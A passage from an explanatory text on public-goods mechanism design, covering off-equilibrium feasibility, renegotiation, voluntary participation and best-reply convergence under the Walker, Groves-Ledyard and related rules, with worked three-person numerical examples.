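| Equal | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 324, 324, 324 |
| Unequal | −9, 9, 9 | 9 | 227, 373, 373 |
| At the limit | −15, 12.2, 12.2 | 9.47 | 89, 440, 440 |

Any of the three people can be the low sender, so there are seven equilibria: the equal one, three efficient unequal ones and three at the limit. In those at the limit, the low sender would like to go lower, and the group buys too much. Page and Tassier show that if people gradually adjust their messages in whichever direction raises their payoff, the equal equilibrium and those at the limit are stable, while the efficient unequal ones are not.

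Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem, because the majority then has a reason to keep raising its messages and the minority to keep lowering them. Page and Tassier call this a hidden variant of the contest to name the largest integer. Groves and Ledyard's theorem remains true, but it doesn't cover a group whose messages drift apart in this way.

Either quasi-linear utility or a large enough γ rules out the extra equilibria. In the example, they disappear once γ exceeds ⅓, because the low sender can no longer afford the penalty. But a large γ also pushes everyone's tax towards an equal share. Setting a minimum message above −9 also removes the extra equilibria in the example.

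### Checking a proof for missed equilibria

Most proofs about tax rules set each person's marginal payoff to zero, which finds only the equilibria in which everyone could still move their message in both directions. To find the others, a reader can place some people at a limit and check whether they would want to go beyond it. They would in Page and Tassier's equilibria, and in the earlier example where fixed cost shares and a ban on negative messages gave 12 units instead of 9. Finding an even number of equilibria is another sign that one may be missing.

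There are no mixed-strategy equilibria if each person's payoff is strictly concave in their own message, whatever the others send, because each person then has a single best message against any probabilities over the others' messages. Walker's rule and Groves and Ledyard's rule both satisfy this condition in the three-person example.

Hurwicz's two-number rule has an unwanted equilibrium in which one person randomizes. Suppose everybody names 9 units, persons 1 and 3 name prices of 10 and 4, and person 2 tosses a coin to choose a price of 0 or 8. Person 2 doesn't care which price comes up, and the others face their Lindahl prices on average, so this is an equilibrium. The group still gets 9 units, but person 1 pays either 0 or 72 instead of the Lindahl tax of 36.

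A proof may also fail to cover cases in which a price or bid is zero. Under Hurwicz's rule, people who name a price of zero pay no penalty for disagreeing about the quantity. With prices of 6, 0 and 0, proposals of 10, 10 and 7 units are therefore also an equilibrium. This equilibrium does no harm, because the average proposal is still 9 units.

A similar case causes a problem under Yang and Hajek's simple bidding rule, which has an inefficient equilibrium where person 3 bids 264 and the others bid nothing. Person 3 could bid slightly less and still win all the capacity, so they never have to compare marginal value with a price. A proof that starts from that comparison misses this equilibrium.

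## Feasible outcomes and balanced money away from equilibrium

The guarantees so far concern equilibrium messages, but a mechanism assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The other outcomes matter partly because they deter people from changing their equilibrium messages. At the equilibrium of Walker's rule, person 3 asks for 5 units and gets a payoff of 81. Asking for 15 instead would raise the total to 19 units at a price of 10, and person 3's payoff would be −19. This deters person 3 only if the group could and would provide 19 units.

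People also face these outcomes until their messages settle. Van Essen and colleagues point out that any change in preferences or costs moves the equilibrium, and that a group may then take a long time to reach the new one.

### Possible, affordable and paid for

An outcome can fail because nobody can produce the quantity, because someone owes more than they have, or because the payments don't cover the cost. Walker's rule avoids only the last problem. Its three prices always add up to 12, so the payments equal the cost.

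In the laboratory, students could request anything from −5 to 15 units. These are some of the outcomes when three people with the original values use Walker's rule:

| Requests | Units | Tax of person 1 | Tax of person 2 | Tax of person 3 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 5, 5 (equilibrium) | 9 | 36 | −18 | 90 | 108 |
| −1, 6, 5 | 10 | 30 | −20 | 110 | 120 |
| −1, 5, 15 | 19 | 266 | −228 | 190 | 228 |
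| 15, 15, 15 | 45 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 540 |
| −5, −5, −5 | −15 | −60 | −60 | −60 | −180 |

If everyone requests 15, the differences between messages are zero, so each person pays 4 per unit for 45 units. Their payments total 540, which exactly covers the cost, but person 1's payoff is −1,215. If everyone requests −5, the rule calls for −15 units and a payment of 60 to each person. The budget balances in the formula, but production can't be negative, so there is no cost saving to fund the 180 in payments.

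Van Essen (2009), in *A Simple Supermodular Mechanism that Implements Lindahl Allocations*, notes that the rules of Groves and Ledyard, Hurwicz, Walker, Kim and Chen can all produce outcomes that people cannot afford. Outcomes stay feasible near an equilibrium that leaves everyone some money and provides some of the good, but sometimes only very near it. For example, if each person has 100, person 3 can afford the equilibrium tax of 90 but owes 110 when person 2 asks for 6 units instead of 5.

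Private limits cause the same trouble in Sharma and Teneketzis's network, where only equilibrium actions are sure to be feasible.

### Kim's rule and the missing 16.5

Kim's rule, published in 1993, gives up balance away from equilibrium in return for better convergence. Each person sends a request rᵢ and a prediction pᵢ of the total quantity x, which is again the sum of the requests. In the example, person 1's tax is

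t₁ = [4 − (r₂ + r₃) + (p₂ + p₃)/3]x + ½(p₁ − x)²,

and the other two taxes follow the same pattern. The expression in square brackets is a price that only the other two people can influence. The last term penalises a wrong prediction, so everybody predicts correctly in equilibrium and the penalties disappear. With requests of 3, −3 and 9 and predictions of 9, the prices are 4 − 6 + 6 = 4, 4 − 12 + 6 = −2 and 4 − 0 + 6 = 10, the Lindahl prices.

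The three prices add up to

12 − 2x + ⅔(p₁ + p₂ + p₃),

which equals 12 only if the predictions are right on average. Suppose the requests are the same but everybody predicts 8 units instead of 9. The prices then add up to 12 − 18 + 16 = 10, so the operator collects 90 plus three penalties of ½, or 91.5 in total. Nine units cost 108, so the operator is short by 16.5.

If everybody predicts 10, the operator collects 19.5 too much. Van Essen and colleagues regularly saw excesses and shortfalls in their student groups, and they count both as a cost. Somebody outside the group has to cover a shortfall, and an excess takes away some of what the group gained from the good. Returning the excess to the people who paid it could change their incentives, as it did with the pivot tax.

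### Keeping taxes within everyone's means

If the only problem is a known limit on the quantity, the planner can provide the nearest feasible amount. In the earlier case, the workshop can make at most 9 units and person 3's A rises to 34. Under Walker's rule with this cap, requests of −1, 5 and 5 are still an equilibrium, because person 3 can no longer raise the quantity by asking for more. The outcome is the constrained Lindahl allocation.

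A planner has more difficulty keeping charges within people's means when only they know how much money they have. If a person with 50 could send every message that a person with 500 could, a rule that never charges people more than they own could never charge either of them more than 50. The messages open to a person must therefore depend on what that person owns. Hurwicz, Maskin and Postlewaite, who first treated this case for public goods, let people understate what they own but not overstate it. A planner can enforce this by asking people to show the money they report.

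Tian (1993), in *Implementing Lindahl Allocations by a Withholding Mechanism*, describes two drawbacks of their rules. Each person must report everyone else's holdings as well as their own, and a small change in one message can make the outcome jump. Postlewaite and Wettstein (1989), in *Feasible and Continuous Implementation*, found a continuous rule for the exchange of private goods. Its outcomes are feasible for all messages, and its equilibria give exactly the constrained Walrasian allocations, even if people can misreport what they own.

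Tian does the same for public goods and the Lindahl allocation. With one public good, each person sends four numbers:

- a request, which may be negative
- a number that helps set the other people's prices, as in Walker's rule
- an amount of money, no larger than what the person owns
- a fraction δᵢ, greater than 0 and no greater than 1.

The planner adds up the requests and provides the quantity closest to that total at which nobody's tax is more than (1 − δ) times the money they reported, where δ is the smallest fraction anyone named. Suppose three people each report 100 and request 15 units, the prices are all 4, and δ is 0.01. The planner then provides 24.75 units instead of 45 and charges each person 99. Everyone can pay this, but the quantity is still far more than anyone wants.

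A cap like this could create bad equilibria, because people who want more units at their own price might be held back by someone else's lack of money. The fractions prevent this because anybody can name a smaller one, which loosens all the caps slightly, and then move the quantity slightly towards the amount they want. With convex preferences, even a small step makes them better off. So in equilibrium everyone must already have their favourite quantity at their own price, which makes the outcome a Lindahl allocation.

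Under the 1993 rule, people keep any money they don't report. Tian's earlier rules had the planner destroy unreported money, which is wasteful and requires somebody to find it. People need not report their money truthfully under the 1993 rule, even in equilibrium. If person 3 owns 1,000, reporting slightly more than 90 is enough.

Tian assumes that people prefer any outcome that leaves them some money to any outcome that leaves them none. Quasi-linear utility violates this assumption, which is not a problem as long as the Lindahl taxes leave everybody some money. But suppose person 3 has only 60. The Lindahl allocation is then about 8.3 units, and person 3's price is about 7.2 per unit, which takes all 60. Tian's rule has no equilibrium in this case because it never takes all the money a person reports.

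### Offers that are always safe to make

Even when people can afford an outcome, it may leave them worse off than having none of the public good, as 24.75 units would here. Van Essen and Walker (2015) designed a rule that protects people from this in *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods*. Each person i names a nonnegative quantity qᵢ and a nonnegative price πᵢ, meaning that i will accept any quantity up to qᵢ if i pays no more than πᵢ per unit. Nobody may offer more money in total than they have.

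If the prices on offer add up to less than the unit cost, the group gets nothing and nobody pays. Otherwise it gets the smallest of the quantities named, and any excess in the prices is returned equally. Suppose all three people have A = 22, so that the optimum is 9 units at 4 each, and they make these offers:

| Person | Most units | Highest price | Price charged | Tax for 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
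| 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | | 15 | 12 | 96 |

These offers are not an equilibrium, because each person could offer a lower price and pay less. But the group can produce the 8 units, everyone can pay, and the taxes cover the cost.

Van Essen and Walker call an outcome acceptable to a person if they like it at least as much as getting none of the good and paying nothing. Under their rule, if a person's own offer is acceptable to them, so is any result it can lead to, because they never pay a higher price or get more units than they named. With convex preferences, if 9 units at a given price are acceptable to someone, so is any smaller quantity at that price. People can therefore protect themselves without knowing anything about the others, and the group can carry out the result of each round while it is still adjusting.

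This safety comes with many bad equilibria. If all three people offer to take up to 2 units at 4 per unit, nobody can raise the quantity alone, and the surplus is 96 instead of 243. The free-riding outcome, in which one person pays 12 per unit for 5 units and the others pay nothing, is also an equilibrium. Since the lowest quantity counts, anyone can block the good by naming zero, and if two people do so, neither can raise the quantity alone. The Lindahl allocation is the only efficient equilibrium and the only strong one, meaning that no group of people could all gain by changing their messages together. Because the inefficient equilibria remain, the rule doesn't implement the Lindahl allocation in Nash equilibrium, even weakly.

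Offers also can't be negative. This matters for the original values, where person 2's Lindahl price is −2. Without compensation, person 2 never wants more than 8 units, so the best equilibrium has 8 units and a surplus of 240.

### Why constant balance takes three people

Two people, unlike three, can't set one another's prices and still cover the cost whatever they report. Suppose person 1's price depends only on person 2's message, person 2's price depends only on person 1's message, and the two prices must always add up to 12. If person 1 changes their message, their own price stays the same, so person 2's price must too. The same holds in reverse, so both prices are fixed in advance, and at fixed prices two people will rarely want the same quantity.

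Sharma and Teneketzis's network mechanism breaks down for two users in a related way. In a circle of two, user 1's tax for an action x becomes

(p₂ − p₁)x + (p₁ − p₂)(b₁ − b₂)²,

where the p's are price reports and the b's are proposed levels, and user 2's tax is the same amount with the opposite sign. If the proposals are close together and x is positive, each user pays less the higher the price they report, so both keep raising their reports. With three users, the money can go to somebody whose own message didn't affect the amount.

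Tian cites a 1987 proof by Kwan and Nakamura that no continuous mechanism can implement the Lindahl allocation for two people and always balance the budget. Van Essen's rule works for two people, but like Kim's, it guarantees a balanced budget only if people's statements about the quantity are correct.

### Outcomes that people would rather undo

People may also refuse to carry out a feasible outcome. If person 3 asks for 15 units under Walker's rule, the group gets 19 units and a total surplus of −57. All three could be better off by agreeing to make 9 units instead and sharing the gain of 300. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, study what a mechanism can achieve when the participants know that they will renegotiate any wasteful outcome.

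If the three people share the gain equally, person 3 ends up with −19 + 100 = 81, the same payoff as in equilibrium, so asking for too much is no longer penalized. If person 3 bargains hard and gets half of the gain, the payoff is 131. Person 3 then does better by demanding a wasteful quantity and being paid to give it up, so the Lindahl equilibrium no longer holds.

Equal sharing happens to do no harm in this example, because at any prices other than the Lindahl prices, somebody would gain by pushing the requested quantity ever higher. Every equilibrium therefore still has 9 units and a payoff of 81 for each person. Whether a mechanism still works depends on how people bargain.

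Maskin and Moore illustrate this with two people and three outcomes. Person 1 always ranks the outcomes a, c, b. Person 2 ranks them c, a, b in state one and b, a, c in state two. The goal is a in state one and b in state two. Without renegotiation, letting person 2 choose between a and b achieves this. In state one, though, both people prefer a and c to b. If they would renegotiate b to a, they end up with a in that state whatever person 2 chooses, and the mechanism still works. If they would renegotiate b to c, person 2 chooses b in order to get c, and Maskin and Moore prove that no other mechanism works either.

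### Two people and a contract

Renegotiation does the most damage when there are two people whose payoffs are linear in money. However they renegotiate, they share the largest possible surplus, so any loss to one is a gain to the other. Fining both of them, the usual remedy when the planner can't tell who lied, no longer works because they would agree to keep the money rather than throw it away.

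Maskin and Moore apply this to a seller who can invest to raise the value of an item to a buyer. Suppose the investment costs 45 and raises the value from 40 to 100. The item is worth nothing to the seller, and no court can verify the investment or the value. The buyer and seller could sign a contract that fixes the price at 99 and lets the buyer refuse. Without renegotiation, the buyer accepts only if the seller has invested, so the seller invests and earns 54.

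With renegotiation, the buyer refuses in either case and then bargains. If the buyer and seller split the gains equally, the price is 50 with the investment and 20 without it. The seller would spend 45 to gain 30, so the seller doesn't invest.

No other contract does better. Any contract must specify what happens if the buyer acts as if the value were 40 while the seller acts as if it were 100. The outcome must cost the buyer enough to deter a lie when the value is really 100, and pay the seller little enough to deter a lie when it is really 40. If the contract prescribes a sale at a fixed price, the buyer pays the same in both cases. If it prescribes no sale, they bargain to a price of 50 when the value is 100 and 20 when it is 40. The buyer's payment can therefore differ by at most 30 between the two cases, so the seller can never earn more than 30 extra by investing.

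Neither refinements of Nash equilibrium nor rules with several stages help, although such rules can implement almost any goal when nobody renegotiates. If both people dislike risk, a contract can punish them both with a random payment, provided the draw happens too quickly for them to renegotiate. Maskin and Moore disagree with each other about whether this would work in practice.

### What a third person changes

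Having a third person receive the fines solves the problem. In a version of the contract for risk-neutral people, the seller announces whether the value is 100 or 40. If the seller says 40, the buyer pays 40. If the seller says 100, the buyer can agree and pay 100, or challenge. If the buyer challenges, there is no sale under the contract, and the buyer pays 65 to the third person. The buyer and seller can then bargain over the item as before.

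If the seller says the value is 100 and it is, the buyer gets 0 by agreeing and 50 − 65 = −15 by challenging, so the buyer agrees. If the value is really 40, the buyer gets −60 by agreeing and 20 − 65 = −45 by challenging, so the buyer challenges. A seller who lies therefore gets 20 instead of 40. An honest seller earns 100 − 45 = 55 by investing and 40 by not, so the seller invests. If the 65 went to the seller instead of the third person, a seller who hadn't invested could say 100 and collect 20 + 65 = 85.

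The third person does not need to know anything about the item. But the buyer might secretly arrange to get the 65 back, and Maskin and Moore leave open whether a contract can prevent such collusion.

With three or more people, the main results about Nash implementation still hold in modified form. Maskin and Moore prove that a goal can be implemented only if it satisfies a version of Maskin monotonicity that compares outcomes after renegotiation. This condition is also sufficient if no outcome is the favourite of two or more people. Their theorems cover goals for which everyone is indifferent among the desired outcomes in each state, as is the case for the Lindahl allocation in the example.

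Maskin and Sjöström describe a stronger result that Sjöström published in 1999 for economies with three or more people. It covers any efficient goal that depends only on people's rankings, picks one outcome per state and leaves nobody with nothing. One mechanism reaches such a goal under almost any reasonable form of bargaining, including standard ones such as an equal split, and it resists collusion. But it relies on people avoiding dominated messages, and Chung and Ely showed that this assumption is fragile.

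### When the planner has second thoughts

The planner may also want to abandon the rules, as Maskin and Sjöström point out. In the earlier lie, everyone reports person 2's A as 10 when it is really 16. The rules let person 2 object and ask for 11 units instead of 8 at the same subsidy of 6 per unit, which raises person 2's payoff from 112 to 121.

A planner who cares about the surplus will not want to provide 11 units. Only somebody whose A is 16 would choose exactly 11 units at that subsidy, so the objection reveals the true values. The planner would then rather switch to 9 units at the Lindahl prices, which would give person 2 only 81. Anyone who expects this will not object, and the group stays at 8 units.

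## Making participation voluntary

If people may refuse to take part, a mechanism has to be individually rational, and whether it is depends heavily on what a person gets by refusing. Person 1's Lindahl payoff of 81 is much better than having no shared good, but it is less than the 112 person 1 would get by staying out if the other two still provided the good.

### When staying out means no good

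*Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) notes that work on public goods and resource allocation commonly assumes that anyone who opts out receives no good and makes no payment.

Groves and Ledyard's rule can fail even this test. With the original values and a penalty weight of 6, its lowest payoff was 24. If the A's are 22, 10 and 34 instead, they still add up to 66, so the optimum is still 9 units, and the equilibrium messages are 3, 1 and 5.

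| Person | Value of 9 units | Groves-Ledyard tax | Payoff | Lindahl tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 12 | 105 | 36 |
| 2 | 9 | 48 | −39 | −72 |
| 3 | 225 | 48 | 177 | 144 |
| Total | 351 | 108 | 243 | 108 |

Person 2 pays 48 for units worth 9. Changing the weight γ wouldn't solve this, because person 2's payoff, −27 − 72/γ, is negative for every positive γ.

Hurwicz proved in 1979 that this kind of failure is hard to avoid. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* summarises the theorem as applying when preferences can vary widely enough and certain continuity assumptions hold. Under those conditions, a mechanism whose equilibria are all efficient and leave nobody worse off than with nothing must implement the Lindahl allocations. Healy's *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations* notes that the theorem also covers private goods, where the outcomes must be those of competitive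 markets.

With quasi-linear utility, a short argument shows why voluntary participation keeps a person's tax from exceeding their Lindahl tax. Suppose a mechanism's equilibria are efficient, its taxes cover the cost, and nobody ever ends up with a negative net benefit. Take an equilibrium with 9 units, and suppose each person's tax rises at a constant or increasing rate as they ask for more. Replace one person's value function with a straight line through zero whose slope p is the original function's slope at 9 units. Marginal values at 9 units are unchanged, so 9 units is still optimal and nobody wants to change their message. But the 9 units are now worth 9p to this person, so their tax can't be more than 9p, which is their Lindahl tax.

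The same argument applies to each person, so nobody's tax can exceed their Lindahl tax. The Lindahl taxes add up to exactly the cost of 108, so nobody's tax can be lower either.

In the original example, Groves and Ledyard's rule left person 2 with a net gain of 24 only because person 2 valued the first few units highly. If person 2's value were −2x instead of 16x − x², the messages would still be 3, 2 and 4, and person 2 would pay 39 for units worth −18 to them.

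Walker's rule always passes this test, because each person can bring the total to zero and pay nothing.

### Mixing the two taxes

Despite these failures, designers favor Groves and Ledyard's rule because people who keep adjusting their messages reach its equilibrium if utility is quasi-linear and the penalty weight is large enough. Under Walker's rule, they often don't. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* therefore combines the two taxes but gives Walker's price differences only a small weight, to reduce the losses while keeping the convergence.

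Suppose the A's are again 22, 10 and 34, the penalty weight is very large, and the weight on the price differences is a fifth of the penalty weight. Without the price differences, everyone would pay 36 and person 2 would lose 27. With them, person 2's price depends on the difference between person 1's message and person 3's. Person 3 sends the higher message, so person 2's price falls from 4 to about 0.6, and person 2 gains about 4.

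The improvement depends on how the people are arranged. If persons 1 and 3 swap places, the difference changes sign, person 2's price rises to about 4.9, and the loss grows to about 35. Averaged over the two arrangements, person 2 loses about 15 instead of 27.

The paper proves that, for groups of any size, the person with the lowest marginal value at the optimum does better under a suitable mixture than under Groves and Ledyard's rule, averaged over all arrangements of the other people. If that person also gets the least total value from the good, Groves and Ledyard's rule hurts them most. The theorem requires a large penalty weight and a much smaller weight on the price differences.

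Each person's price also has to depend on the messages of their neighbours on either side. Walker's original pattern, which uses the next two people around the circle, can make the worst-off person do worse on average in larger groups. Even with the better pattern, there are always some groups in which the mixture makes the worst loss bigger.

### When the others carry on without you

A neighbour who refuses to help pay for a street lamp still gets its light. Suppose the people who join use a mechanism that gives them the Lindahl allocation for their own group. Anyone who stays out enjoys the good for free but can't add to it. With the original values, the payoffs are as follows.

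| Who joins | Units | Payoff of person 1 | Payoff of person 2 | Payoff of person 3 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 243 |
| 1 and 2 | 6.5 | 42.25 | 42.25 | 139.75 | 224.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 9.5 | 90.25 | 61.75 | 90.25 | 242.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 112 | 64 | 64 | 240 |
| 1 only | 5 | 25 | 55 | 115 | 195 |
| 2 only | 2 | 40 | 4 | 52 | 96 |
| 3 only | 8 | 112 | 64 | 64 | 240 |

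If everybody else joins, person 3 gets 81 by joining and 139.75 by staying out, and person 1 gets 81 by joining and 112 by staying out. Only person 2 prefers to join, because staying out would leave person 2 with 9.5 units, more than they want, and no compensation.

Dividing the cost differently can't solve this. To keep all three participating, a mechanism would have to give them at least 139.75, 112 and 61.75, or 313.5 in total, but the largest possible surplus is 243.

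Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*, model participation as a two-stage game. Everyone first decides whether to join, and those who join then play the mechanism, knowing who else has joined. They conclude that full participation is often not an equilibrium.

The game in the table has three equilibria. In one, person 3 joins alone. In another, person 2 also joins but pays nothing, since an eighth unit is worth nothing to person 2 at the margin. Both give 8 units and the same payoffs as the collection box. In the third, which is worse, person 1 alone provides 5 units because person 3 would rather have those free than help pay for 9.5.

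### Larger groups

In *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (2008), Saijo and Yamato extend the result to people who differ from one another. It holds for any mechanism that gives Lindahl allocations to whoever joins, whatever the equilibrium concept. Considering only Lindahl mechanisms is not very restrictive because, by Hurwicz's theorem, an efficient mechanism that leads to other outcomes leaves some people worse off than having no mechanism at all. If nobody dislikes the good, staying out is at least as good as having no mechanism, so these people would rather not join.

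Their strongest theorem covers quasi-linear utility in which y units are worth β ln y to a person, with β differing between people. At least one person in every group of two or more then wants to leave.

When everyone has the same β and a unit of the good costs 1, each person pays β under the Lindahl rule and the group provides nβ units. Someone who leaves saves β, but the amount provided falls to (n − 1)/n of what it was, which reduces their benefit by β ln(n/(n − 1)). That loss is 0.69β in a group of two and 0.01β in a group of a hundred. It is always less than the saving, so each person gains by leaving if the others stay. When people differ, the person with the smallest β always gains by leaving, because the others provide at least as much as they would if they all had that same β.

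Small groups sometimes do better with Cobb-Douglas utility, under which people at the Lindahl allocation spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on the public good. By Saijo and Yamato's formula, two identical people both join if that fraction is at least a half. The threshold rises to about 80 per cent for three people and about 97 per cent for ten. As a group grows by adding people like its existing members, everybody eventually prefers to stay out. Saijo and Yamato see this as support for Mancur Olson's 1965 conjecture that larger groups are less likely to provide public goods.

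Whether a person joins also depends on what they expect others to do. Someone who expects everyone else to leave if they do compares joining with the good not being provided, while someone who expects nobody else to leave compares it with staying out while the rest carry on. In a group of 100 identical people with logarithmic values, a person joins only if they expect at least 63 of the other 99 to pull out when they do. In a group of ten, they must expect at least six of the other nine to pull out.

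### Outsiders who can provide the good themselves

The 139.75 is based on the assumption that person 3 can't buy any units after staying out. Suppose instead that anyone can buy units at 12 each. Person 3 wants 8 units in total, even if that means paying for all of them, while persons 1 and 2 together want only 6.5. Persons 1 and 2 buy none because they know person 3 will bring the total up to 8. After paying 96, person 3 is left with 64, less than the 81 from joining.

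The fallbacks of persons 1 and 2 don't change, because the others would already provide more than either would pay for alone. The three fallbacks now total 112 + 61.75 + 64 = 237.75, which is less than 243, so some division of the cost would keep all three participating. Person 1 would still leave under the Lindahl taxes, however.

In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) use the term "exit equilibrium" for the outcome after one person leaves. They use it to study computer networks in which each user's spending on security also protects others. They prove that no system of taxes can guarantee optimal spending, keep everyone participating and avoid a deficit in every such network.

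One of their examples is a star, in which the central user's spending protects everyone, while each outer user's spending protects only that user and the centre. Suppose that a user with protection z has an expected loss of e^(−z) and that each unit of protection costs c < 1. With three users, it is best for only the centre to invest, until each user's expected loss is c/3.

If the centre left, it would invest only until its loss was c. It would spend much more by staying in, so it needs a subsidy of at least c(ln 3 − ⅔), or about 0.43c. If an outer user left, the centre would invest for two, and the outer user's expected loss would rise from c/3 to c/2, so neither outer user will pay more than c/6 to stay. Their payments total at most about 0.33c, which leaves the mechanism with a deficit of at least about 0.1c. With N users, a mechanism can collect at most c(1 − ln N) on balance, which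 is negative for three or more.

Their other example is a group whose security depends mostly on its least protected member. The parameter ρ is larger the more that member matters, and a deficit is unavoidable when there are more than 2(e/2)^ρ users. When ρ is 1, any group of three or more runs a deficit, but when ρ is 5, groups of up to nine can avoid one. In those groups, a mechanism with the same three-part tax as Sharma and Teneketzis's reaches the optimum, balances its budget and keeps everyone participating.

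Some networks are also exceptions because leaving is unattractive. If a user's own spending protects it less than the same spending by others does, there can be an exit equilibrium in which the user who leaves has to invest and everyone else relies on that investment. Person 3 is in this position when outsiders can buy units. The impossibility therefore applies to designers who don't know the network or its users' preferences in advance.

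In their simulations of users who gain more from their own spending, the tax schemes come closer to working as users depend less on one another. But a mechanism then has less to improve, because users already invest nearly the right amounts without one.

### Refusing to pay afterwards

People can also wait until the mechanism has chosen an outcome and then keep their money. Healy studies this case, assuming that the group produces as much as it can with the remaining payments.

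In the example, the Lindahl taxes are 36, −18 and 90. If person 1 withholds the 36, the group can still afford 6 units, and person 1 gets 96 instead of 81. Person 3 would not gain by withholding the 90, because that would leave only enough for 1.5 units. Concentrating the cost on one person can therefore help make participation voluntary. If person 3 owed the whole 108 and refused to pay, none of the good would be produced, so person 3 would prefer to pay and end up with 63.

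This solution fails if no single person values a unit at its full cost. Suppose all three A's are 12. The optimum is then 4 units, with a surplus of 48. But anyone who withholds a payment saves 12 for each unit lost, and no unit is worth that much to one person. So nobody pays, however the planner divides the cost. Healy also proves that under standard assumptions, as a group grows by adding people like its existing members, the outcomes that pass this test approach producing none of the good.

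Healy concludes that these mechanisms need coercion, such as fines or a threat to produce nothing if anybody refuses to take part. The threat has to be believable. If person 3 leaves, persons 1 and 2 would each have to give up 42.25 to carry it out.

### Comparing with life before the mechanism

A third fallback is the equilibrium people would reach without the mechanism. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) use it in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* for groups whose members keep adjusting their actions to raise their own payoffs. A regulator moves money between the members through payments that always add up to zero.

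They show that nobody loses in this sense only if the total payoff is at least as high as before. The regulator must then give each member their old payoff plus a share of the gain. In the example, sharing the gain over the collection box equally gives the taxes of 4, −2 and 106 from the earlier plan and payoffs of 113, 65 and 65. These payoffs are also just above the fallbacks of 112, 61.75 and 64 for people who can buy units outside the mechanism.

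With three or more members and concave payoffs, the regulator can aim for any goal that doesn't lower the total payoff. With two members, balanced payments restrict the regulator to outcomes where the total payoff has zero slope in at least one member's action.

Yan and colleagues find that favouring one member can leave nobody better off. For example, a regulator who chose the quantity to suit person 2 would choose 8 units. The total payoff would be 240, the same as under the collection box, so there would be no gain to share.

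The transfer formula uses each member's payoffs before and after the change, which are private in the example. Person 1's tax of 4 depends on what 8 units are worth to person 1, not just on marginal values. By Laffont and Maskin's theorem, a mechanism therefore couldn't extract this information at a Nash equilibrium unless the planner knew the shape of people's value functions. The fallback also assumes that the whole mechanism disappears, so by itself it doesn't ensure that no one would leave while the others stayed.

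### Shutting people out, or signing them up early

If the group can keep non-members from using the good, staying out means having none of it, and the first fallback is the right one. Sharma and Teneketzis use this fallback, which suits a phone that gets no signal unless it joins. It is less suited to their example of a town that reduces pollution, because the town's neighbours also benefit. In the three-person example, people would join even if they could make the good for their own use. Alone, they would get 25, 4 and 64.

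In *Optimal provision of a public good with costly exclusion*, Gravel and Poitevin (2019) study a good that has to be produced separately for each quantity that people consume, which makes exclusion costly. They find that providing different quantities to different people is still often optimal when the authority is imperfectly informed. In *Collective Upkeep*, Madsen and Shmaya (2024) design rules for groups that maintain a shared good through regular non-monetary contributions, such as the users whose data feed a recommendation engine. Partial exclusion, with up to two tiers of membership and more access for those who contribute more, discourages people from lying about their costs. To stop people from leaving, the designer moves some of the burden from members with intermediate costs to some with high costs.

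Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) report that efficient participation can be an equilibrium when a good comes in only one size. Suppose the choice is between a 9-unit lamp costing 200 and no lamp. Persons 1 and 3 together value the lamp at 288, but neither would buy it alone. If those two join, neither can leave without losing the lamp, and person 2 gets the light for free.

People could also commit before they learn their own preferences. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* suggests looking at constitutions this way, along with organisations whose members change from year to year. If three people know that their A's will be 22, 10 and 34 but not who will get which, Groves and Ledyard's rule gives each an expected payoff of 81. The prospect of losing 39 is then a reason to refuse only if they dislike risk.

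But committing early doesn't stop free riding. With the original values, someone who doesn't know their role would expect 104.5 from staying out while the other two carry on, and 81 from joining. To prevent this, the agreement has to lapse if anyone refuses to sign, so that each person compares 81 with the 80 they could expect from the collection box.

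## Whether participants reach the equilibrium

Because nobody in a network knows enough to work out the equilibrium in advance, designers rely on people finding it by trial and error. Whether they find it depends on how strongly they react to one another's messages. In the three-person example, Walker's rule and Groves and Ledyard's rule both give 9 units at equilibrium, but people who adjust in the simplest way reach it under only one of them.

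### Replying to the last round

Suppose the three people play repeatedly. After each round, they see everyone's messages, and in the next round each sends the message that would have been best against the others' latest ones. Economists call this Cournot best reply.

Under Walker's rule, person 1 wants the total x at which marginal value, 22 − 2x, equals the price, 4 + m₃ − m₂. That gives x = 9 − (m₃ − m₂)/2. Subtracting what the others have asked for leaves person 1's best reply, and the same steps work for the other two:

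- Person 1: m₁ = 9 − 0.5m₂ − 1.5m₃
- Person 2: m₂ = 6 − 1.5m₁ − 0.5m₃
- Person 3: m₃ = 12 − 0.5m₁ − 1.5m₂

The equilibrium messages of −1, 5 and 5 satisfy all three equations. Now suppose that everybody starts one unit too high.

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | −9 | −3 | −3 | −15 |

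If all three participants start with messages one unit too high and each responds to the others' last messages, the messages become two units too low, then four too high, then eight too low. Prices depend only on the differences between messages, so a mistake that everyone shares leaves them unchanged. Each person therefore still wants 9 units, sees the other two together asking for two units too many, and makes the whole correction alone, while the others do the same. Multiplying the differences by a constant doesn't help, because a shared mistake doesn't change them.

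Mistakes that cancel out also grow, by about a third each round. The total then stays at 9 units while the prices and taxes move further from their Lindahl values each round. If participants instead take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, the total can swing between 10 and 8 forever.

Hurwicz's two-number rule does no better. Once people disagree about the quantity, each names a price of zero to avoid the penalty. If all three do so, their personal prices return to 4 each. At that price they want 9, 6 and 12 units, and the error in the total then doubles every round. Sharma and Teneketzis's network rule uses the same three-part tax and has the same problem.

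### The penalty weight

Groves and Ledyard's penalty makes people reluctant to move far from the others' average, μᵢ. Setting marginal value equal to marginal tax gives

22 − 2(m₁ + 2μ₁) = 4 + (2γ/3)(m₁ − μ₁)

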